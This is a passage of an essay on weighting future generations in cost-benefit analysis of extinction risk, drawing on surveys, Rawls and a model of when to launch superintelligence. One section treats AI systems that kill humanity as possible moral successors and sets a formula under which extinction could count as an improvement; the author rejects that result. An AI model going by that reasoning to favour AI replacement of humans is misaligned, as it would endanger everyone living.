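Most of the case for prevention remains with a multiplier of 1. Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over a century and a project costing $1 billion a year that would remove a hundredth of that risk. When he counted only the 7.6 billion people then alive, his simulation gave an average cost of about $9,200 per year of life saved. He thought this was less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than much health spending in rich countries.

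### What living people would lose

Living people can care about later generations whether or not those generations have any claim of their own. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He also borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which infertility has prevented any births for decades. Nobody in that story dies early. Scheffler still expects that most of us would despair, and that much of what we do would come to seem pointless. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that may take fifty years needs there to be patients by then. He thinks that writing a novel or keeping up a tradition also depends on there being people in the future, though less obviously.

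If he is right, a strict person-affecting view can give some weight to the next generations, because their absence would be bad for people who exist. It is harder to say how much weight. In the infertility story, people know for decades that no one will come after them, while a sudden AI catastrophe might leave nobody time to despair. The loss would then count only if it can be bad for someone that their projects fail after their death. The size of the loss also depends more on whether anyone comes after us than on how many people do, so the argument gives little reason to prefer a multiplier of 3.7 to one of 2.5.

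To put a number on such concerns, Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to include altruistic willingness to pay, or what people would pay to honor their moral commitments. They rely on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when someone violates a commitment they hold, and that willingness to pay is the best measure of the loss. US agencies have already done this. When the Justice Department analyzed rules on access to buildings, it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay so that wheelchair users could get in. It noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if each person would pay only a few pennies.

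Shulman and Thornley have in mind goods that do little for people alive today, especially shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilization. If each American would pay $5 a year for such goods, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year.

Adding the same $5 a year would hardly change a break-even estimate for extinction, because it would raise the stakes by less than 2 percent. On the figures used earlier, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk is worth about $940 billion to living Americans for their own protection, or roughly $285 per person per year for ten years. To reach the multiplier of 2.1 that a century of American births gives at full weight, each person would have to pay about another $310 a year for their own descendants and other people's. The $5 is an assumption, not a survey result, so the true figure could be much higher. But a multiplier based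 on willingness to pay has to reflect what people would actually pay, which the number of births does not determine.

### The objection that altruism counts benefits twice

Economists have a standard reason for leaving altruism out, which Theodore Bergstrom and Michael Jones-Lee developed in work on the value of safety. Suppose two neighbors, Ann and Ben, would each pay $100 for a program that protects them both, and each cares about the other's welfare half as much as their own. The program costs each of them $140. If an analyst counts only their own interests, the program fails, because the benefits total $200 and the costs $280. If the analyst adds $50 for each neighbor's concern about the other, the benefits rise to $300 and the program seems to pass. But Ann herself loses $40, and Ben's equal loss bothers her as much as losing another $20, so by her own standards she is $60 worse off.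 The same is true of Ben.

The mistake was to count each neighbor's concern for what the other gains but not for what the other pays. If both were counted, the program would fail, as it did at the start. Jones-Lee allowed an exception for people who care about others' safety but not about their money.

Shulman and Thornley accept the objection for benefits to other taxpayers but think it fails for future generations, who will not have to pay for what we fund now. If Ann's unborn grandchild took Ben's place in the example, the grandchild would gain as much as Ben did and pay nothing, so the analyst would not be overlooking a cost to the grandchild. Ann would pay $140 and get $100 worth of protection for herself and $50 worth of satisfaction on the grandchild's behalf, which would leave her $10 better off.

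The reply works only if the living pay. If the government borrows the money, people born later will pay part of it back, and Ann should care about her grandchild's taxes as well. A permanent ban on superintelligence would harm later generations far more than taxes would if it deprived them of much longer lives. In such cases the analyst has to subtract what the living would pay to spare their descendants these harms.

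Another possible reason for leaving out altruism is that people who care can give to charity. Shulman and Thornley answer that many would contribute only if they knew others were contributing too, and taxes can guarantee that.

### What surveys show about concern for future people

Most people say extinction would be bad, but few think it uniquely bad until someone reminds them of the future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was larger between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Participants who chose the last two were judging extinction to be uniquely bad.

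Other groups saw changed versions. In one, the catastrophes killed nobody but left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children. Another added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In a "utopia" version, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

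| Sample | No prompt | Sterilization | Reminder of the long term | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults (1,251) | 23% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults (855) | 19% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | not tested | not tested | 77% |
| People whose main cause is existential risk (71) | 86% | not tested | not tested | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and forget what comes later. In a version about zebras, for whom people presumably feel less than for humans, 44 percent of the British sample found extinction uniquely bad.

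The 23 percent is weaker evidence against counting the next generations than it seems. With 8.2 billion people alive and 12 billion births to come, someone who gives full weight to a century of births should find extinction uniquely bad only if they expect yearly births to return to their previous level within about 70 years of the smaller catastrophe. A participant who expected a slower recovery could count every birth for a century and still choose the first difference.

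The sterilization version bears more directly on whether people not yet born should count, because it separates lost births from deaths. More than 80 percent of the British participants and more than 90 percent of the Americans who saw it ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. But many may have been thinking of living people who want children, or of growing old in a world with no young workers, and a strict person-affecting view would count those harms too.

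Caviola and colleagues tested neutrality by asking 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and then to add one person. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 on average and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.1. These averages are about equally far from 4, so they fit neither neutrality nor the asymmetry. Adding a person with a neutral life also scored slightly above 4. In an earlier survey by Dean Spears about a couple considering another child, nearly 75 percent of respondents thought the child's possible happiness and possible suffering both mattered to the decision, while only 15 percent thought suffering alone did.

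Reinstein's evaluators were cautious about these results. Bruers had only weak confidence in the rejection of neutrality, since people might answer differently if given other options. The second, anonymous evaluator objected that an average of conflicting moral views may not match anyone's view. A score of 5.1 could come from a group in which some people are neutral and others think a new happy life is a great gain. The scale also doesn't compare a new life with a death, so it can't provide a value for w.

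Surveys about saving lives at different dates do produce a ratio. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney questioned about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, respondents chose between two pollution programs that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. By varying the numbers, Cropper and colleagues estimated that the median respondent considered one life today equal to 2.3 lives in 5 years, 6 in 25 years and about 44 in 100 years. Nearly half preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 a century from now.

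Applying those ratios to births would lower the century multiplier from 2.5 to roughly 1.2. But respondents' reasons suggest that many doubted the later program would be needed or would work, rather than thinking that later lives matter less. Among those in a Washington-area poll who always chose the present, 31 percent said technology would find ways to save people in the future, and 15 percent said the future was uncertain. Another 32 percent said one should live day by day, which sounds like a preference for the present. About a tenth of all respondents preferred saving fewer lives later to saving more lives now, some out of a sense of responsibility to future generations.

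In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) asked 401 people different versions of the question. Their answers varied widely, depending on whether the wording brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind, and in many versions people showed no preference for the current generation. The ratio of 44 to 1 therefore depends too much on one wording of the question to be used as a weight for people born in 2100.

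People may still feel less for future people even when they judge future and present lives to be equal. In the experiments in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, participants felt less distress at future suffering than at present suffering, and gave less to a charity that helped future people than to one of the same type that helped people now. Asking participants to vividly picture the future suffering reduced the gap in distress.

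The newest large study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), uses data from 2022 to 2024. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants in the United States and China said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and fewer than 10 percent said it would be good. The three reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were a duty to protect future generations, the loss of human progress, and the pain of those who die. The median American thought the world should spend 11 percent of its income on reducing the risk and guessed that it spends 2 percent.

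People express less concern about extinction when they have to weigh it against other priorities. Americans who ranked eight social issues put extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Americans' median estimate of the risk this century was 5 percent, and their median threshold for making its reduction society's highest priority was 30 percent. In China the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

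The 30 percent can't be used as a break-even probability, since a measure can be worth its cost without being the top priority. It also doesn't seem to reflect the number of lives at stake. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. Those participants then gave a median of 9.5 percent for extinction, compared with 20 percent among people who had not seen the city question, but they did not rank extinction any higher against other issues. Training in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change the ranking either. If people barely respond to the difference between a city and the world, we can't infer from their answers whether they would multiply the stakes by 2.5 to account for the next century of births.

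Together, the surveys provide some support for giving people not yet born a weight above zero, but almost none for any particular weight. Half weight is a defensible compromise for someone who finds both zero and full weight implausible, but it isn't based on any measurement.

### AI systems as successors

Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that caused human extinction might survive it. If they went on to build a civilization of their own, their lives might matter too, and they might be far more numerous than the people they replaced. Matthew Barnett raised this possibility in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), before his 2026 case against delay. He compares three moral perspectives and finds that only one clearly supports a long delay for safety, and he does not find that one compelling. He notes that a standard total view is not limited to humans. In its most familiar form,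 it counts anyone who is conscious.

Even without an AI catastrophe, everyone alive today will die and be replaced by people who do not yet exist. If the next century matters because it will contain good lives, it is not obvious that those lives must be human. The violent deaths of 8.2 billion people would still be a disaster, but good nonhuman lives might substitute for the future human lives that extinction would prevent.

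Let r be the value of the AI lives that extinction makes possible, as a fraction of the value of the human lives it prevents. The century multiplier becomes

1 + 1.46 × (1 − r)

The figure is 2.5 when r is zero and 1.7 when r is one half. When r is 1, only the deaths of living people count. If r exceeds about 1.7, killing everyone counts as an improvement under the formula. The same arithmetic seemed earlier to let a baby boom cancel billions of deaths, and anyone who rejected that result has the same reason to reject this one.

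One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that the kinds of beings that exist might matter much more than their number. The commenter also expected that other people, if they reflected carefully, would come to share many of the commenter's values. Nobody has comparable reason to expect this of an AI system that had just killed its makers, even though it would have learned a great deal from human writing.

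Whether AI systems can be conscious is unsettled. Someone who thinks the lives of AI systems are equally likely to be worth as much as the human lives lost or to be worth nothing should set r to one half. That halves the stakes that the births add. With 50 years of births, for example, the multiplier would be 1.4 instead of 1.8.

r is also smaller than it first appears, because only AI lives that would not have existed if humanity had survived can make up for lost human ones. If humanity survives, AI systems will probably exist too, and some of them may have good lives. Some AI catastrophes would also leave no successors. For example, someone could use AI to help design a virus that kills everyone who could keep the computers running.

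The challenge is weakest against the concerns of living people. Parents who hope for grandchildren want particular relationships, which a society of contented machines would not give them. Scheffler's cancer researcher needs human patients. Someone who counts the next generations because they will be our own descendants can therefore set r to zero. Someone who counts them because good lives are valuable wherever they occur has to form a view about machine consciousness before choosing a multiplier for AI.

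## Whether a cutoff after a century or two can be defended

Anyone who counts only people born in the next two centuries has to explain why the count ends there. Suppose two sisters will have equally happy lives, one born 199 years from now and the other 201 years from now. A 200-year cutoff values the older sister's life at $10 million and the younger sister's at nothing, although nothing about the sisters explains the difference. Moving the cutoff to 300 years would create the same problem for people born just before and after that date.

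A cutoff might still be reasonable if people owe less to distant generations, if nobody can forecast that far ahead, if voters would refuse to pay for more, or if counting more generations leads to absurd conclusions.

### Family ties

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, including which generation they belong to. They do know that they all live at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. To prevent this, Rawls suggests treating them as heads of families who care about their descendants. Partridge's *Rawls and Posterity* quotes the original 1971 text, in which this goodwill covers "at least two generations."

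Rawls uses family ties to connect all generations, so his argument doesn't support stopping at grandchildren. Parents decide how much to leave their children and grandchildren by asking what they could fairly have claimed from their own parents and grandparents. Every generation reasons the same way, so the duty continues indefinitely. Rawls is also asking what we should leave to people who will exist, whereas extinction determines whether future people exist at all.

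Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, asks why family feeling should extend to two generations and not three. He argues that if it covered only two, Rawls's heads of families could agree to save just enough for those two and let resources run out afterward. One answer is that people who care about their children must also care about what their children care about, which includes the grandchildren, and so on for later generations. Hubin thinks Rawls cannot use this answer without making his assumption about families unnecessary. But he adds that justice may require only a duty to the next generation or so.

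A cutoff after a century or two would be a strange limit on the harm we may do. *Rawls's informal presentation* (2012), a set of course notes on *A Theory of Justice*, points out that poisoning people three generations away is just as bad as poisoning people two generations away.

Other philosophers have looked for limits in what people can feel. John Passmore, whose *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) became, according to Grey (2004), a standard target in environmental ethics, wrote of a "chain of love" between generations. People cannot love descendants they will never know, but they love their grandchildren and hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren to love. *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* (2019) builds on this idea, accepting that love and sympathy can reach our children and grandchildren while people in the remote future remain faceless to us. But it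 notes that most of us also feel little for strangers on the other side of the world today. If weak feelings were a good reason to leave out people in the remote future, they would also be a good reason to leave out those strangers.

Martin Golding argued in 1972 that people have obligations to future generations to the extent that those generations belong to the same moral community. On this view, the obligation could fade if later people came to live by very different values. Hubin objects that this makes duties depend on the community in an odd and undesirable way. Golding's view also doesn't imply a cutoff at any particular date, since values could change completely in 50 years or hardly at all in 300.

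Family ties give people a reason to care more about the near future, but it weakens gradually with each generation. A grandmother who cares about her grandchildren shouldn't suddenly stop caring at some later generation of her descendants.

### The limits of forecasting

Population forecasts for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 20 billion, so any estimate of births in the 23rd century is rough. But leaving those births out amounts to forecasting zero births, which is fewer than any of the forecasts imply. If yearly births are equally likely to be 50 million or 150 million, the sensible estimate is 100 million.

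A better argument for a cutoff is that we often can't predict the effects of our choices that far ahead. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives the example of a driver who might run over either the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent. Nobody can say which would be better for people in 2200. Preventing extinction looks like an exception, because extinction has an obvious effect on everyone who would have come later. Thorstad is less confident of this because he found three important factors that earlier calculations had missed, and he infers that there are probably others.

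This is a reason to put less trust in the later part of a long count. An analyst can respond by reporting the first century separately or by giving later births less weight because they are less certain. Rawls allows the second approach, since he objects to giving people less weight only because they live later.

### What voters will accept

The political argument for a cutoff starts from how much the world would have to spend under a very long count. The table shows the most the world should pay to lower the probability of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, using the earlier value of $2 million per life.

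| People counted | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Alive today | $1.6 trillion |
| Plus 100 years of births | $4 trillion |
| Plus 200 years of births | $6 trillion |
| Plus one trillion future people | $202 trillion |

The last figure is more than a year and a half of the world's entire output. Shulman and Thornley say this kind of argument "overshoots". Its defenders use it to show that humanity should do significantly more to prevent catastrophes, but it also supports extreme sacrifices by people alive today. In their example, a government following the argument could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a tiny risk. It could also build underground colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, whose residents would train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.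 Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could keep such a policy, because it would lose the support of most citizens.

Toby Ord disagreed in a forum discussion of their chapter. He argued that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices anyone can demand. Most people already hold both beliefs about people alive today. They think foreigners matter as much as their neighbors, but they don't conclude that governments should tax citizens into poverty to help people abroad. Ord also noted that his proposals are moderate. The world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on protecting itself from existential risks, and he had suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, with 1 percent of output as a possible long-term target.

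He was told that such views may well avoid extreme demands, but that a government cannot use them to decide where to stop. An official needs to know how much a measure must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs. A century-long count provides that number, since the $4 trillion in the table works out to a required cut of 0.0000025 percentage points per billion dollars.

A cutoff is an unreliable way to protect taxpayers. On the earlier figures, a program that costs 20 percent of world output for ten years and halves the risk breaks even at a 2.9 percent probability of extinction when only living people count. Voters might refuse to pay for it, and the horizon couldn't be shortened any further to rule it out. A limit on the total sacrifice, as Ord suggests, would address the problem directly. Rawls also sets a limit, since in his theory each generation owes only its fair share of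 what is needed to establish and maintain just institutions, however much later generations would gain from more.

What voters will pay for also doesn't determine who matters. Rawls says that a democratic government may not override a clear public decision about how much to save for the future, but that the decision can still be unjust. He thinks it deserves extra suspicion because the people it harms are not there to object. If voters cared only about the next ten years, that would limit what their government could do, but it would not show that children born in year 11 have no value.

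### Enormous numbers and later dangers

Some people want a cutoff mainly because they distrust any argument that depends on trillions of lives. Thorstad shows that such totals can shrink a great deal without one. He considers William MacAskill's scenario in which 10 billion people live in each century for the next 500 million years, or 50 quadrillion people in all. This assumes that humanity survives every century. If the risk of extinction is instead r per century, the expected number of future people is

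10 billion × (1 − r) ÷ r

This is only 40 billion if the risk is 20 percent per century, about 1 trillion if it is 1 percent, and about 10 trillion if it is 0.1 percent. People who think humanity faces many serious dangers therefore have less reason to expect an enormous future, and preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow.

This problem affects a short count much less. As calculated earlier, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year from other causes lowers a century's expected births by only about 5 percent. The following table extends this calculation to longer periods, assuming births stay at 100 million a year after 2125. At that rate, about one trillion people would be born over 10,000 years.

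| Background risk per year | Births lost over 100 years | Over 200 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9% | 90% |
| 1% | 35% | 54% | 99% |

If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, they raise the break-even probability by about 3 percent of its value when the count covers a century, and almost tenfold when it covers 10,000 years.

Thorstad adds that keeping the risk low for thousands of years requires cooperation between generations that can't punish one another for carelessness. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, later generations cannot undo it, however careful they are. A century-long count depends on only three or four generations being careful.

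However, the expected number of future people can remain very large even after accounting for later dangers. Thorstad also recalculates a scenario in which people settle the solar system and 10 billion billion of them live in each century. A 20 percent risk per century still leaves an expected 40 billion billion people. Giving this scenario a one-in-a-million chance would add 40 trillion people to the expected total. Thorstad doubts that humanity will get through a dangerous period and then become permanently safe, but even a small chance of this would make the total very large again.

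A cutoff removes these numbers, but wanting to avoid a conclusion is a poor reason to exclude people. Rawls makes a similar complaint about economists who give future welfare less weight so that their theories no longer require huge savings. He calls this "purely ad hoc" and takes it as a sign that the underlying theory is wrong. If the real objection is to betting everything on tiny chances of vast benefits, a rule about tiny chances would address it while still counting the younger sister.

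### A minimum, a compromise or a falling weight

None of the four grounds explains why the older sister should count fully and the younger one not at all. Someone who uses a 200-year count could reply that it was never meant as a claim that the sisters should count differently.

One possible reply is that the count is a minimum. If a measure passes when the analyst includes only 100 years of births, it would also pass with more, provided that later lives are good on the whole and later people don't bear much of the cost. The analyst can then leave out the distant future without claiming that it has no value. But this argument cannot justify rejecting a measure that fails. At a 1 percent risk, the program that costs 20 percent of world output fails with 100 years of births and passes with 200, so someone who cares about both centuries can't reject it based on the shorter count alone.

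Another defense of the cutoff is that it is a compromise between people who count only the living and people who count everyone, but it is hard to get a multiplier of 2.5 by averaging their views. Counting one trillion future people gives a multiplier of about 123, so someone who finds the two views equally plausible would get an average of 62. To get 2.5, they would have to give the view that counts everyone only about a 1 percent chance of being right.

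Bargaining might produce a lower number. Lewis mentions a "moral parliament", in which a person's competing moral views have seats and negotiate like political parties. A party for the living might agree to count a century of births in return for a promise that nobody will ask for more. Societies make similar bargains when they set a voting age, even though people don't suddenly become wiser at 18. But an election needs a definite list of voters, and a cost-benefit calculation doesn't, because it can easily give people partial weight.

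The most convincing reply is that the cutoff approximates a weight on future births that falls gradually. The table compares the usual cutoffs with counts that have no end date but give each year's births slightly less weight than the previous year's. As before, births stay at 100 million a year after 2125.

| Yearly fall in weight | Multiplier with no cutoff | Cutoff that gives a similar result | Multiplier with that cutoff |
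|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 | 50 years | 1.8 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 100 years | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 3.6 | 200 years | 3.7 |

If weights fall by 0.5 percent a year, the sister born in year 199 counts for about 37 percent and the sister born in year 201 for almost the same. The multiplier hardly changes, so someone who prefers falling weights can still use the round figures for 50, 100 and 200 years.

Giving future people less weight each year still needs a justification. The risk of extinction from other causes can partly justify it, since people who may never be born should count for less in an expected total. But for that risk alone to justify a decline of 1 percent a year, it would have to be 63 percent per century, which is far higher than most estimates. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a count with no end date would include about 102 billion expected births and have a multiplier of about 13.

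The rest would have to come from family feeling or something like it. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, defends "discounting for kinship", on which a generation may give more weight to people closely related to it. He thinks the idea works best for decisions that concern the whole world. Discounting for kinship fits Passmore's chain of love better than a sudden cutoff does. A difficulty is that family ties become more numerous as they weaken. A person born seven generations from now could have 128 ancestors in today's generation, whose combined concern may be large even if each cares only a little.

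Partridge offers a motive that would fade more slowly. He thinks healthy people need to care about causes and institutions that will outlast them. Someone who devotes their life to a university or a language wants it to survive, whether or not their own descendants are there to enjoy it. Anyone moved mainly by concerns like these should use a smaller yearly fall, which gives a higher multiplier.

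### A horizon that moves every year

A 100-year count made in 2025 covers births through 2124, and one made in 2026 covers births through 2125. This shift matters little for measures that take effect at once. Under the births table's projections, the multiplier for the next 100 years falls slowly, from 2.5 today to 2.3 in 2035 and 2.0 in 2075, because the population grows while births decline.

The moving horizon causes more trouble when today's choices have effects beyond it. Suppose a cheap lining for a waste dump will fail in 2130 and kill 1,000 babies born that year. In 2025, a government with a 100-year horizon gives those deaths no weight and buys the cheap lining. By 2031 the deaths fall within the horizon, and at $10 million per life the government should be willing to pay up to $10 billion to replace the lining. Everyone could have predicted this change of mind. If the weight on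 future deaths instead fell by 1 percent a year, preventing them would be worth about $3.5 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in 2031, so the government would probably choose the better lining at the start.

A present-only count has a more severe version of the problem, because the people it leaves out start to matter as soon as they are born. Lewis points out that on this view, spending $1 billion to reduce the risk of extinction in 2028 was worth less in 2018 than spending it to reduce the 2018 risk by the same amount, because some of the people alive in 2018 would have died by 2028 and those born since would hardly count. Yet a present-only count made in 2028 would include them fully. Replying to a comment, Lewis worried that this "temporal parochialism" might be self-defeating, since people in every period could be better off if each generation also looked after later ones.

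A forum critic raised a related problem for Bostrom's rule about when to launch superintelligence. Suppose the rule gives a wait of three years. A year later, some people have died, others have been born, and the average person again has 40 years left. If the rule still gives a wait of three years each time it is reapplied, the launch never happens.

This does not follow from Bostrom's formula if safety research progresses as the formula assumes. The formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, and this level stays the same when new people replace those who die. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, living people do best if the launch happens once the risk reaches 18.6 percent. Repeating the calculation each month would give the same level while the risk kept falling, so the launch would happen after eight months, as planned.

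A rolling 100-year count also produces a launch date. The original plan was to wait about nine years. If people repeat the calculation every year and the ratio of future births to living people stays the same, they launch after about eight years, when the risk has fallen to 8.6 percent. They launch earlier because the original plan gives less and less weight to what people lose by waiting as those alive at the start die. The rolling count replaces them with newborns, who would also gain from an early launch.

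The critic's worry comes true if progress keeps failing to arrive. Suppose the risk stays at 20 percent, but each year researchers expect it to start falling by 10 percent a year. Under a present-only count, the best choice is then to wait another eight months every time, and under a 100-year count, it is to wait another nine years. Counting future births does not prevent endless postponement in this case, and it makes each postponement longer.

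The remedy is to revise the forecast of progress when it turns out to be wrong. But if people decide that research will never reduce the risk further, waiting has no benefit under the formula, and launching is the better choice even at alarmingly high risks, up to about 97 percent, or 96 percent if a century of births is counted.
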